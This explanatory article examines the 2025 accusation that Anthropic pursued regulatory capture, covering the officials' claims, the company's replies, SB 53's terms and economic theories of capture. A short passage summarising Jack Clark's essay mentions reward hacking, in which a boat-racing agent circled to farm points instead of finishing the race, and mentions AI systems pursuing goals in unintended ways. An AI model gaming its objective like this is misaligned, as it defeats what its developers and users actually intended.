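# How the 2025 regulatory-capture charge against Anthropic affected AI safety advocacy coalitions

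## What did White House officials accuse Anthropic of in October 2025?

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency, accused the AI company Anthropic of spreading fear about AI to obtain regulation that suited its business. He also blamed the company for a wave of state AI bills. Anthropic's leaders disputed this. The accusation also affected the legislators and small non-profits that had written those bills and campaigned for them. Some of them shared positions and allies with Anthropic, and in some cases funders. Over the next year they had to decide whether to defend the company, keep away from it or carry on as before.

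### The term and the people

Regulatory capture means that a regulated firm or industry shapes the rules, or influences the officials who enforce them, to serve its own interest instead of the public's. Suppose a town's established barbers sit on the board that licenses barbers and vote to require another thousand hours of schooling for newcomers, citing hygiene. Fewer new shops open, and haircuts cost more. Technology companies did something similar in the early 2020s when, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*, they lobbied until state legislatures passed digital privacy laws that the industry had approved. Capture is hard to prove or disprove from outside because a rule that protects incumbents nearly always has a respectable public purpose as well.

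By October 2025, Anthropic was large enough for the suspicion of regulatory capture to make sense. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, and it sells the Claude family of AI models. Its chief executive put annualised revenue at $7 billion, up from $1 billion nine months earlier (Amodei, 2025, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*). That December, its head of national security told a Senate subcommittee that only three private companies in the world were worth more (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

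Sacks was a venture capitalist who had been chief operating officer of PayPal and had co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. He held the White House post from January 2025 to March 2026 as a special government employee, a part-time status that let him keep his business career. Gizmodo pointed out that while he was in office, Craft had invested in Vultron, which makes AI tools for federal contractors. Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser on AI until June 2026, had come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Both men helped write the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. They had spent years backing start-ups and believed that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies in a race with China.

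Vice President JD Vance had hinted at the same suspicion in Paris in February 2025. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors. (The column discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic.) Vance did not name a company, as Sacks later did when he accused Anthropic.

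### Clark's essay

The exchange began with a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. He published the text on 13 October as "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" (Clark 2025, *Import AI 431*). It opens with a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark argued that with AI, people turn on the light and find a "real and mysterious creature". He added that some people were spending a great deal of money to persuade the public that it was only a machine.

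Beneath the imagery, Clark argued that AI systems had become more capable for over a decade as developers trained them with more computing power, and he saw no technical barrier ahead. Developers grow these systems more than they design them, so they do not fully understand the result. Tests of Anthropic's newest model had found more signs of situational awareness, meaning behaviour that suggests a model registers what it is. AI systems also pursue goals in ways nobody intended. Clark recalled a 2016 boat-racing game in which an AI agent, trained to maximise its score, drove in circles and set itself on fire to hit the same high-scoring barrel repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Lastly, AI tools had begun writing parts of their successors' code.

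Clark then turned to politics, where his requests were more modest than his imagery might suggest. He wanted people in AI to talk less about particular disaster scenarios and listen more to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders. He said the public should then force companies such as Anthropic to disclose information: economic data for people worried about jobs, monitoring data for people worried about children's safety, and details of misaligned behaviour for people worried about misalignment. He did not name a bill or a state. eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* summarised the piece as an argument that policymakers underestimate AI's existential risks, which leaves out most of its last third.

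A reader who already thought that Anthropic traded on alarm could read one passage as evidence of a plan to do so. Clark wrote that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". He expected some crisis to come and concluded that a transparency regime should exist beforehand. But he published the passage in his own newsletter, which he would have been unlikely to do if he were trying to hide a plan.

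### What Sacks and Krishnan wrote

Sacks replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Pietsch (2025) reported the post for Bloomberg the same day in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

The first claim is about Anthropic's motives for its statements, while the second is about what caused the state bills and could be false even if the first were true. Sacks gave no evidence for either in the post. Gizmodo found little to suggest that Anthropic had single-handedly brought about state AI rules. The newsletter writer thezvi went much further in *AI #138 Part 2*, saying that Sacks knew the second claim was false. He wrote that Anthropic had nothing to do with the origin of these bills and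 had fully endorsed only one that he could remember. He is openly hostile to Sacks, and he is more certain about what Sacks knew than any evidence could justify. His point about the endorsements carries more weight because it is a matter of record. He also noted that Sacks had praised the bill Anthropic endorsed, California's SB 53, only a week earlier as a candidate for a national framework.

Within a week, Sacks had added a charge of partisanship to the charge of commercial self-interest. A Bloomberg column of 15 October, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025), treated his post as the latest sign of a frustration that had been building for months. Sacks denied that he was targeting the company and pointed out that the White House had recently approved the Claude app for government use (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump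 administration*). He said the hostility came from Anthropic, whose strategy was to position itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration" (Axios, 2025, *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*). By 20 October he was writing of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). The charge of partisanship is distinct from that of self-interest, since a company interested only in profit would have had good reason to avoid a fight with the administration that was buying its software.

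Krishnan had joined in during the first week with a different target, the AI safety lobby. Nolan reports that he shared one of Sacks's posts and argued that the lobby, along with effective altruism, had traditionally allied itself with the left and was angry at losing influence. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI risk a top priority.) Krishnan called these groups the "AI safety industrial complex" and accused them of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws" that would bind the whole country.

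The long extract in thezvi is calmer than those phrases. Krishnan granted that the safety organisations employed smart people, many of them his friends, who did good technical work. But he complained that they all thought alike and filtered the evidence. He asked how many of their staff put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10%, and why organisations such as Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker in the field, paid for most forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. He thought policy work was hard to trust when an ideology lay behind it.

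Some people who disliked Sacks's post agreed with some of this criticism. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge academic who studies AI risk, conceded that forecasting had not always drawn on a wide enough range of expertise, and that AI safety advocates had lobbied and influenced the previous administration in particular. On the question of funding, thezvi said that hardly anyone else wanted to pay for such forecasts. He added that Open Philanthropy had given $863,143 towards a project of Arvind Narayanan, one of the sceptics Krishnan wanted the safety groups to engage with.

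### The replies

Clark gave Sacks a conciliatory reply on X. He wrote that Anthropic had over 300,000 business customers, many of them start-ups, and had learned from working with them the value of simple rules with a threshold to protect small firms. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine. He said Anthropic had supported SB 53 because its requirements were light and it would produce evidence for a later federal law, and he offered to work with Sacks's team. He told Bloomberg that the attack was "perplexing" and that Anthropic and the administration were "extremely lined up" in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

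Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, was Anthropic's most prominent outside defender, but his support did not help much. On 20 October he called Anthropic "one of the good guys", alongside Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. He also criticized labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist", which 404 Media took to mean Elon Musk's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Hoffman disclosed that Greylock, the venture capital firm where he is a partner, had invested in Anthropic, so his endorsement could not settle a dispute about commercial motives. He is also a major donor to the Democratic party. Sacks replied that the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against the president had now vouched for Anthropic, and that this was all anyone needed to know, and Musk agreed in one word.

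Amodei published his statement the next day, without naming Sacks. He wrote of "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policy positions and spent most of the statement showing how much the company had in common with the administration. He pointed to a $200 million agreement with the Department of War, Claude's $1 price for federal agencies, Anthropic's public praise for the AI Action Plan, and the former Trump officials on an advisory council. He also quoted Vance twice with approval. In response to the charge of political bias, he cited a Manhattan Institute study that had found Anthropic's model less biased than most rivals.

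Amodei answered the capture charge itself with three points about Anthropic's conduct. The company preferred one federal standard to many state laws and had proposed such a standard months before. It had backed SB 53 only because Congress was too slow, and the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups were also among its most important customers, so harming them made no sense. These points are reasonable, but the second also gives the charge some support. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported the revenue exemption and "in fact proposed an early version of it". That is good evidence against a plan to crush small firms, but he was also admitting that a regulated company had helped shape the regulation. 404 Media read the passage as saying that Anthropic withheld its support until the exemption was in, though Amodei did not write that.

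Amodei did not directly address Sacks's claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for the state bills. He also did not mention the safety groups that Krishnan had attacked, so any defense of their independence was left to them.

Reporters disagreed about Anthropic's motives. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on long experience of corporate spin to judge that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". 404 Media argued that many critics of the industry would agree with Sacks that talk of fearsome AI flatters the companies that build it and helps incumbents steer regulation. But it found the point hard to accept from Sacks and Musk, who had found more direct ways to influence policy. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator whom Albergotti quotes, accepted that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried but still called the company's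 mission hypocritical, because it benefits from presenting safety as a problem that can be worked on while it keeps building.

### The capture charge and the front-group charge

Sacks's accusation, the capture charge, concerns Anthropic's motive. A related accusation, the front-group charge, concerns the independence of AI safety groups, which are non-profits that campaign for laws on the risks of advanced AI. People who make this charge say the groups act for Anthropic or its investors.

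The capture charge and the front-group charge need separate tests, because either could be true without the other. Evidence on the capture charge includes which rules Anthropic asks for, whom they burden, and whether the company ever supports rules that cost it more than its rivals. Evidence on the front-group charge includes who funds the groups, where their staff come from, who drafts their bills, and whether they oppose Anthropic when they disagree with it. Anthropic could be cynical while a non-profit with no tie to it wanted the same law out of conviction, or the company could be sincere and still have paid for its allies.

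In October 2025 the two charges were easy to conflate. If Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the state bills, then the legislators and campaigners who thought they were responsible must have been its instruments or its dupes. Albergotti summarized Sacks's core claim as being that the whole "AI safety" conversation is a commercial tactic, which would implicate many people who have never worked for Anthropic. Platformer attributes the phrase "doomer industrial complex" to Sacks, and Krishnan used a very similar one. But in the extract that thezvi prints, Krishnan complains about shared ideology and shared funders, and does not say that the groups take instructions from Anthropic.

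The groups were already facing similar questions about Musk's backing. On 10 October, four days before Sacks's post, Nathan Calvin of the non-profit Encode accused OpenAI of intimidation. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode and The Midas Project, a watchdog that monitors AI companies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI wanted to know about their contacts and funders, especially Musk. OpenAI said it was preserving evidence for its lawsuit with Musk. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode, had not been behind SB 53 and had never spoken to the group, in a response reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*. Within one week, people in the industry and in government had cast supporters of the same California law as tools of two competitors, Musk and Anthropic.

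### The advocates and where they stood

Encode had three full-time employees, including Calvin, its general counsel, according to Goldman (2025), *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*. Sneha Revanur founded it at 15. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed her for its podcast, credits the group with helping to pass AI safety laws in California and New York and with fighting preemption, a federal measure that overrides state laws. The Secure AI Project backed the same two laws, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, lobbies mainly in Washington. The Alliance for Secure AI, led by Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser, speaks largely to conservatives. The Future of Life Institute is older and better known; in 2023 it organised an open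 letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months.

The two most important legislators here are Democrats Scott Wiener and Alex Bores. Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Bores, a New York State Assembly member, sponsored the RAISE Act, a similar bill that had passed the legislature and still needed the governor's signature when Sacks posted.

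Anthropic and these advocates had been on the same side twice in 2025. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly endorse SB 53; OpenAI said after the law passed that it could "live with it", The Decoder reports. Anthropic and the safety groups also opposed a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate struck out that summer. They partly agreed on China too. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed a Senate vote to make chip makers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to countries of concern, and Amodei argued in his statement that Chinese access to American chips endangered American leadership far more than any state law could.

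Their disagreements were older and in some ways deeper. In 2024 Wiener had introduced a stronger bill, SB 1047, with Encode among its sponsors. Anthropic pressed for amendments that weakened it. Gizmodo says Anthropic opposed the bill, while thezvi says the company came to view it mildly positively after the changes but conspicuously declined to endorse it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Anthropic had not endorsed the RAISE Act either.

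Anthropic and the campaigners also wanted different things from Washington. Amodei saw state laws as a stopgap until a uniform federal standard arrived, while the campaigners saw them partly as leverage. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project later told Transformer that advocates would refuse a weak deal on preemption and that stronger state laws gave them more bargaining power. Anthropic was also training increasingly capable models, which the Future of Life Institute had asked every lab to stop doing, at least for a while.

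## Does the regulatory-capture argument hold up?

According to the capture argument, a new rule costs every company about the same amount. A large company can spread that cost over its large sales, but a small rival cannot, so the rival stops growing, sells out or never starts. The large company then keeps customers and prices it would otherwise have lost. If Anthropic expected this, it had a commercial reason to ask for AI rules, and public fear of AI would help it get them.

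The argument mostly fails at the third step for SB 53, because the law does not affect small rivals. It is harder to dismiss for Anthropic's 2026 proposals, which included a federal regulator that would screen advanced models before release.

### Stigler and raising rivals' costs

The classic statement of the regulatory-capture argument is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He reasoned that a politically powerful industry would want rules rather than money because new firms would enter to claim a share of any subsidy, whereas control over entry protects existing firms. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

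Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. He also overclaimed, which an anniversary essay in ProMarket lists first among the article's weaknesses, with that famous sentence as the main example.

Stigler qualified his theory by arguing that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so regulators usually give them something. When the government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. An exemption for small AI companies therefore isn't enough to refute his theory, because incumbents might accept it to get the rest of the law passed, although it does reduce what they can gain.

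Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a firm profits from a rule that also costs it money. They imagined one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. If the rule raises the fringe's costs, the fringe produces less and the market price goes up. The dominant firm gains if, at its current output, the price rises by more than its own average cost:

ΔP > ΔAC

Suppose a rule adds $2 to the small firms' cost per unit and 50 cents to the large firm's, and the price rises by $1. The large firm now earns 50 cents more on each unit, even if none of its rivals goes bankrupt. Salop and Scheffman noted that a mandatory product standard might shut out rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

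Safety paperwork does not fit this model neatly. *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, observes that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs. A risk report costs the same whether a developer answers a million queries or a billion. Because it does not change the cost of the next query, a rival that stays in business has little reason to raise its prices. A fixed cost helps an incumbent mainly when it is large enough to drive a rival out of the market or keep it from entering. The capture charge therefore depends heavily on the size of the cost, which people who make the charge seldom estimate.

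A rule may be worth having even if it favours incumbents. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the view of Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory. Peltzman accepts that drug-safety requirements may do good on balance, but notes that large firms can afford them far more easily than small innovators can. He makes a similar point about the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which were meant to make banks safer but led many smaller banks to leave the business. Showing that a rule favours incumbents therefore identifies a drawback, but doesn't establish that the public would be better off without the rule.

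### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's model fits the AI safety coalitions better than either of these. Yandle, an economist, went to Washington in 1976 to review proposed regulations and was surprised to find that some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of the rules. He explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers like them because their legal competitors have to close. The two groups don't have to meet for the model to apply.

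Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) added a way to spot the bootleggers, who care more about a rule's details than its principle. A bootlegger wants a ban on Sunday sales but would never support a ban on Sunday drinking. Yandle's clues include tougher standards for new plants than for old ones, exemptions for existing firms, and rules that prescribe a particular technology. His main example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. The producers of dirty coal celebrated along with most environmental groups.

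In the capture charge, Anthropic is the bootlegger, and groups such as Encode are the Baptists. Campaigners can't answer the charge against Anthropic by proving that they are sincere, because the bootleggers-and-Baptists model already includes sincere campaigners. Proof that Anthropic profits from a law also doesn't show that the campaigners work for Anthropic, so the front-group charge needs separate evidence.

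Anthropic also fits the role of Yandle's bootlegger poorly. His bootleggers keep quiet and are "simply in it for the money", whereas Anthropic itself makes a large part of the moral case for regulation. Yandle had seen something like this by 1999, when corn growers defended the ethanol subsidy by appealing to global warming, and he described such firms as bootleggers in Baptist costumes. But a company can also believe its moral argument and profit from it, and the model does not help much with that case because it assigns each group one motive.

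### What SB 53 requires, and of whom

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A developer that crosses only the computing threshold has light duties. It must publish a short report with each new frontier model, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report dangers.

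A large frontier developer must do considerably more:

- write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and review it every year
- publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a frontier model
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns

Only large developers face the law's civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts about five to eight companies in this class, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic.

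Few of Yandle's clues are present. The law sets the same duties for old and new companies of the same size, and it does not prescribe a technology. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law only requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors. An incumbent that wanted expensive barriers would have had reason to fight for the audit requirement.

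The charge has some support in the legislature's finding that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Making frameworks compulsory therefore cost those companies little, while a later competitor would have to build one from scratch. This resembles the cheap mandatory standard that Salop and Scheffman described.

The thresholds could also change, so a start-up that is exempt today might not stay exempt. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, and the statute states that additional legislation may one day be needed for smaller companies. But the department can only make recommendations, and these must keep the definition of a large developer aimed at "well-resourced" companies.

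### How much might compliance cost?

There seems to be no public estimate of SB 53's compliance cost, so the calculation below assumes that the full set of duties costs $5 million a year, enough for a small team of specialists, some lawyers and some outside testing. The large developer's revenue is Anthropic's reported annual run rate of $65 billion in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) takes that figure from a Bloomberg story with unnamed sources. The other revenues are invented.

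| Company | Annual revenue | Assumed annual cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $65 billion (reported run rate) | $5 million | 0.008% |
| Firm just above both thresholds | $510 million (assumed) | $5 million | 1% |
| Start-up below the computing threshold | $20 million (assumed) | $0 | 0% |

If both firms pay the same compliance cost, the firm just above the thresholds pays about 127 times as large a share of its revenue as the large developer, whatever the cost is. A $20 million cost would take 3.9% of the smaller firm's revenue and 0.03% of the large developer's. So Sacks is right that a fixed cost falls more heavily on a smaller company.

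But the start-up in the last row pays nothing. Without the exemption, the same $5 million would have taken a quarter of its revenue, the kind of burden people imagine when they hear that regulation kills start-ups. The burden falls instead on the firm in the middle, which has trained a frontier model and sells just over half a billion dollars of services a year. Losing one percent of revenue would annoy such a firm but is unlikely to keep it out of a business where computing costs so much more. The companies Brookings names are far bigger than this, so for now a firm harmed this way is mostly hypothetical.

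The calculation leaves out the cost of keeping track of many state laws. An exempt start-up still has to find out that it is exempt, perhaps in dozens of states. Sacks's original complaint about state bills is more plausible as an objection to their number than as a description of SB 53. It also supports a single federal standard, which Anthropic said it wanted too.

### The stronger case: a regulator for new models

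The capture argument became more serious in 2026 because Anthropic asked for stronger regulation. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, the company proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, to screen advanced models before their release. Unlike a law that requires companies to publish documents, an agency that can refuse permission has the power over market entry that Stigler wrote about.

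Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, repeated the capture charge in August after the investor Gavin Baker claimed on a podcast to have heard that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic denied that Amodei had said this. In the argument on X that followed, Sacks warned against a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He said new models would queue for testing and approval, and that China would not impose the same delay on itself. Kahn reports that Sacks summed up the disagreement by saying that Amodei thought frontier AI too powerful to spread widely, whereas Sacks's own side thought it too powerful to centralise.

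A queue would delay Anthropic's own models, probably among the first, so it is a reason to think the policy is bad but not that Anthropic would profit from it. The capture charge depends instead on the complaint about centralisation, specifically on whether the agency would also delay companies trying to catch up.

Amodei answered that it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tried hard to make proposals that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage, and pointed to exemptions based on revenue, training cost or capability. Kahn agreed with him about regulation in general. He wrote that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they must comply with food-safety rules that big chains probably find easier to bear. The comparison is less reassuring for AI, because a city can lose a few restaurants without prices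 rising, but a rule that deters one newcomer could matter if only five to eight companies are at the frontier.

The conflict of interest is plainest with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. They are cheap, and some customers had begun to use them instead of Claude. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign a letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, urging Washington not to restrict them. Critics, including some administration officials, saw Anthropic's security warnings as an attempt to hinder competitors before its public share offering, according to *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Hindustan Times. Vishal Misra, a vice dean at Columbia University's engineering school, said that frightening the public "gives them leverage to get regulations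 done in their favor".

A screening rule could hit open models especially hard even if it never mentioned them. Their developers cannot promise the regulator, as developers of closed models can, to monitor users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, because other people already have copies. That is also the safety argument for treating open models differently, so it is hard to separate safety motives from commercial ones. Kevin Bryan, an innovation researcher at the University of Toronto, defended Anthropic, arguing that users immediately strip the safeguards from open models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". SB 53 does little to open models. As worded, it does not make a start-up a frontier developer for adapting somebody else's huge open model, because the definition covers whoever used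 the computing power to train that model.

In September Amodei went further in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing that the leading companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Sacks replied that they wanted to suspend antitrust law to "form a cartel". The conservative columnist Erick Erickson took up the argument in Townhall. His best point was that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb and a start-up cannot, while liability grows with the harm a product does. Erickson wrote that Amodei had asked for transparency and third-party audits but had said nothing about product liability. Yandle had similarly observed that polluters preferred federal rules to the common law because judges in common-law cases could shut them down and because no industry could build a cartel around court cases.

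Erickson also objected that METR, a likely evaluator, shared funders with Anthropic. But he disclosed at the end of the column that he had asked Claude to connect the evidence and had published what it wrote with only a few edits. Claude's agreement that Anthropic is running a campaign for regulatory capture is not independent evidence of one. The point about fixed costs is sound, but the column's factual claims need to be checked against other sources.

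A joint slowdown resembles another of Yandle's examples. In the 1990s, federal protections for the spotted owl forced the timber company Weyerhaeuser to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land. They also kept other loggers out of more than five million acres of federal forest. Lumber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser's quarterly profit rose 81% from a year earlier. A limit on everyone's output can enrich the companies that already have plenty to sell. For AI, the result depends on who has to slow down. If the limit applies only to the leading companies, the ones behind them catch up and Anthropic loses its advantage, but if it applies to those companies too, it could preserve Anthropic's lead for as long as the limit lasts.

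### Anthropic's record on actual bills

A company that wanted regulation as a barrier would presumably lobby for heavy regulation. In 2024 and 2025 Anthropic mostly lobbied for less.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans that met certain standards and let the state sue them before any harm occurred. In its 2024 letter on the bill, Anthropic objected to both. It wanted the attorney general to be able to sue only once a catastrophe was imminent or had happened, and it opposed a new state agency with power to set and enforce safety requirements. It wrote that the legislature should "focus the bill on holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". It argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices and that an agency without experience of building frontier models might get them wrong. Anthropic obtained many of the changes it wanted but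 did not endorse the amended bill.

Jack Clark complained in 2025 that New York's RAISE Act posed "a real risk to smaller companies" because it could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations. At the time, the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train a model. Some of those developers might have been smaller than Google, but none was a small company in the ordinary sense. Clark's warning was weak for the same reason as Sacks's similar warning about SB 53 a few months later.

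This looks like ordinary lobbying, in which a company tries to lighten its own obligations. It could also count as capture in the broad sense, since a company that persuades legislators to drop enforcement may be shaping the law to serve its own interest. Calling it capture assumes that the stronger bill would have served the public better, which many people in AI safety believe and Sacks does not. The record does not support Sacks's version of the charge, because lobbying to reduce compliance costs is a poor way to raise them for rivals.

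The positions of the other large companies also count against the charge. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and none of them endorsed SB 53. Google and Meta could have paid for compliance more easily than Anthropic, so they should have supported these bills if the bills protected big companies from small ones. A defender of the charge could reply that Anthropic was already doing most of what SB 53 required and wanted the advantage this would give it over its large rivals. That is possible, but it would be strange for a company of Anthropic's size to fight for an advantage worth a few million dollars a year.

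A dispute in Illinois tested Erickson's claim about liability more directly. OpenAI supported SB 3444, a bill that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused over $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify if it had published a safety plan and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill in April 2026. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), which credits WIRED with the first report, quotes Anthropic's head of state government relations calling the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261, which would make developers publish safety and child-protection plans and hold them liable when their models seriously harm a child.

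The liability shield in SB 3444 would have protected Anthropic too, so Anthropic's opposition to the bill is evidence against the idea that it wants audits to escape liability. The evidence is not conclusive, because Anthropic gave up little by opposing a bill that experts told Munis was unlikely to pass, and its opposition embarrassed its main competitor. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on AI liability bills, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

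Anthropic also changed its position. In 2024 it wanted liability after a catastrophe and no new agency with power over safety standards, but in 2026 it wanted audits and a regulator that could stop a release. Between the start of 2025 and August 2026, its annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion to a reported $65 billion. A cynic would say that Anthropic came to support regulation once it could afford to comply. Anthropic could reply that the models had become much more dangerous over the same period and that safety testing had matured. Both explanations fit the timing.

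### What would distinguish sincere support from self-interest?

Anthropic's support for SB 53 reveals little about its motives because the law placed little burden on the company. Support for a bill that had a real chance of passing and would burden Anthropic more than its competitors would be better evidence. A bill imposing strict liability for catastrophes, even on developers who had followed their own safety plans, might meet those conditions. If Anthropic campaigned for it, self-interest would be a poor explanation.

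Anthropic's private requests would be even more informative, because they would show what the company asks for when it does not expect an audience. Yandle's advice to look at the details applies to proposed amendments, drafts and records of meetings with legislators. The charge would be stronger if Anthropic had asked for tighter rules for open models and looser ones for closed models, a lower revenue threshold without a safety reason, or a technical standard that only its existing methods could meet. It would be weaker if Anthropic had asked to keep small firms exempt and to strengthen enforcement against the largest developers, including itself.

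Economists could use market data to test the effects, but this would not settle the motive. They could look for developers that deliberately stay just below the $500 million threshold, or for companies that abandon frontier training and cite compliance as the reason. They could also ask large developers what SB 53 has cost them, which would replace the $5 million assumed above with an actual figure.

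## How did advocacy groups and legislators respond in the first weeks?

The clearest defences of Anthropic in October 2025 came from commentators speaking for themselves, none of whom led a group that had campaigned for SB 53. Those groups' best-documented statements were about OpenAI, which had subpoenaed several of them. When a group defended SB 53 or denied having a secret backer that month, it was often responding to OpenAI rather than David Sacks.

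### Who defended Anthropic

Most of the people thezvi quotes against Sacks's post defended Jack Clark's sincerity rather than Anthropic's policies. The economist Samuel Hammond asked whether Sacks had considered that Clark meant what he wrote. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon called Clark's sincerity obvious, which carries some weight because OpenAI competes with Anthropic. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge academic who conceded some of Krishnan's criticisms, thought nobody would publish an essay that sounded so odd to ordinary readers without believing it.

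That is a reasonable argument about Clark, since a cynical lobbyist would probably have written something duller, but it doesn't settle the capture charge.

thezvi added two arguments about Anthropic's conduct. He found it laughable that a company bent on regulatory capture would pick a fight with the president's AI adviser, and he believed that Anthropic would oppose the vast majority of proposed state AI bills if anyone asked it. The first argument is weaker than it looks. A company can seek favourable rules in Sacramento without any goodwill in Washington, at least until Congress overrides the state. The second is a guess, although Anthropic's habit of asking for lighter bills supports it. His defence also included a complaint, that Anthropic had mostly been "deeply disappointing" to people trying to pass bills.

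Others turned the charge back on the White House. Ó hÉigeartaigh joked about hearing of regulatory capture from a government whose key AI posts had gone to associates of the investor Peter Thiel and executives from Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether Sacks was being hypocritical, given his background in Silicon Valley money, and whether Anthropic was, since it expressed fear of AI while raising and spending billions to advance it. Both questions are fair, but hypocrisy on Sacks's part would not make him wrong about Anthropic.

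thezvi's newsletter that week noted that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman, had accused Trump of helping the AI industry and crypto donors at the expense of his base and of manufacturers. Her complaint shows that Sacks could not count on his whole party when he presented AI regulation as a project of the left, though she was not responding to him or endorsing Anthropic. thezvi believed that Sacks wanted to create a partisan split where polls showed almost none, and urged readers on every side not to be provoked into one. Advocates who agreed with thezvi had a good reason to stay out of the argument.

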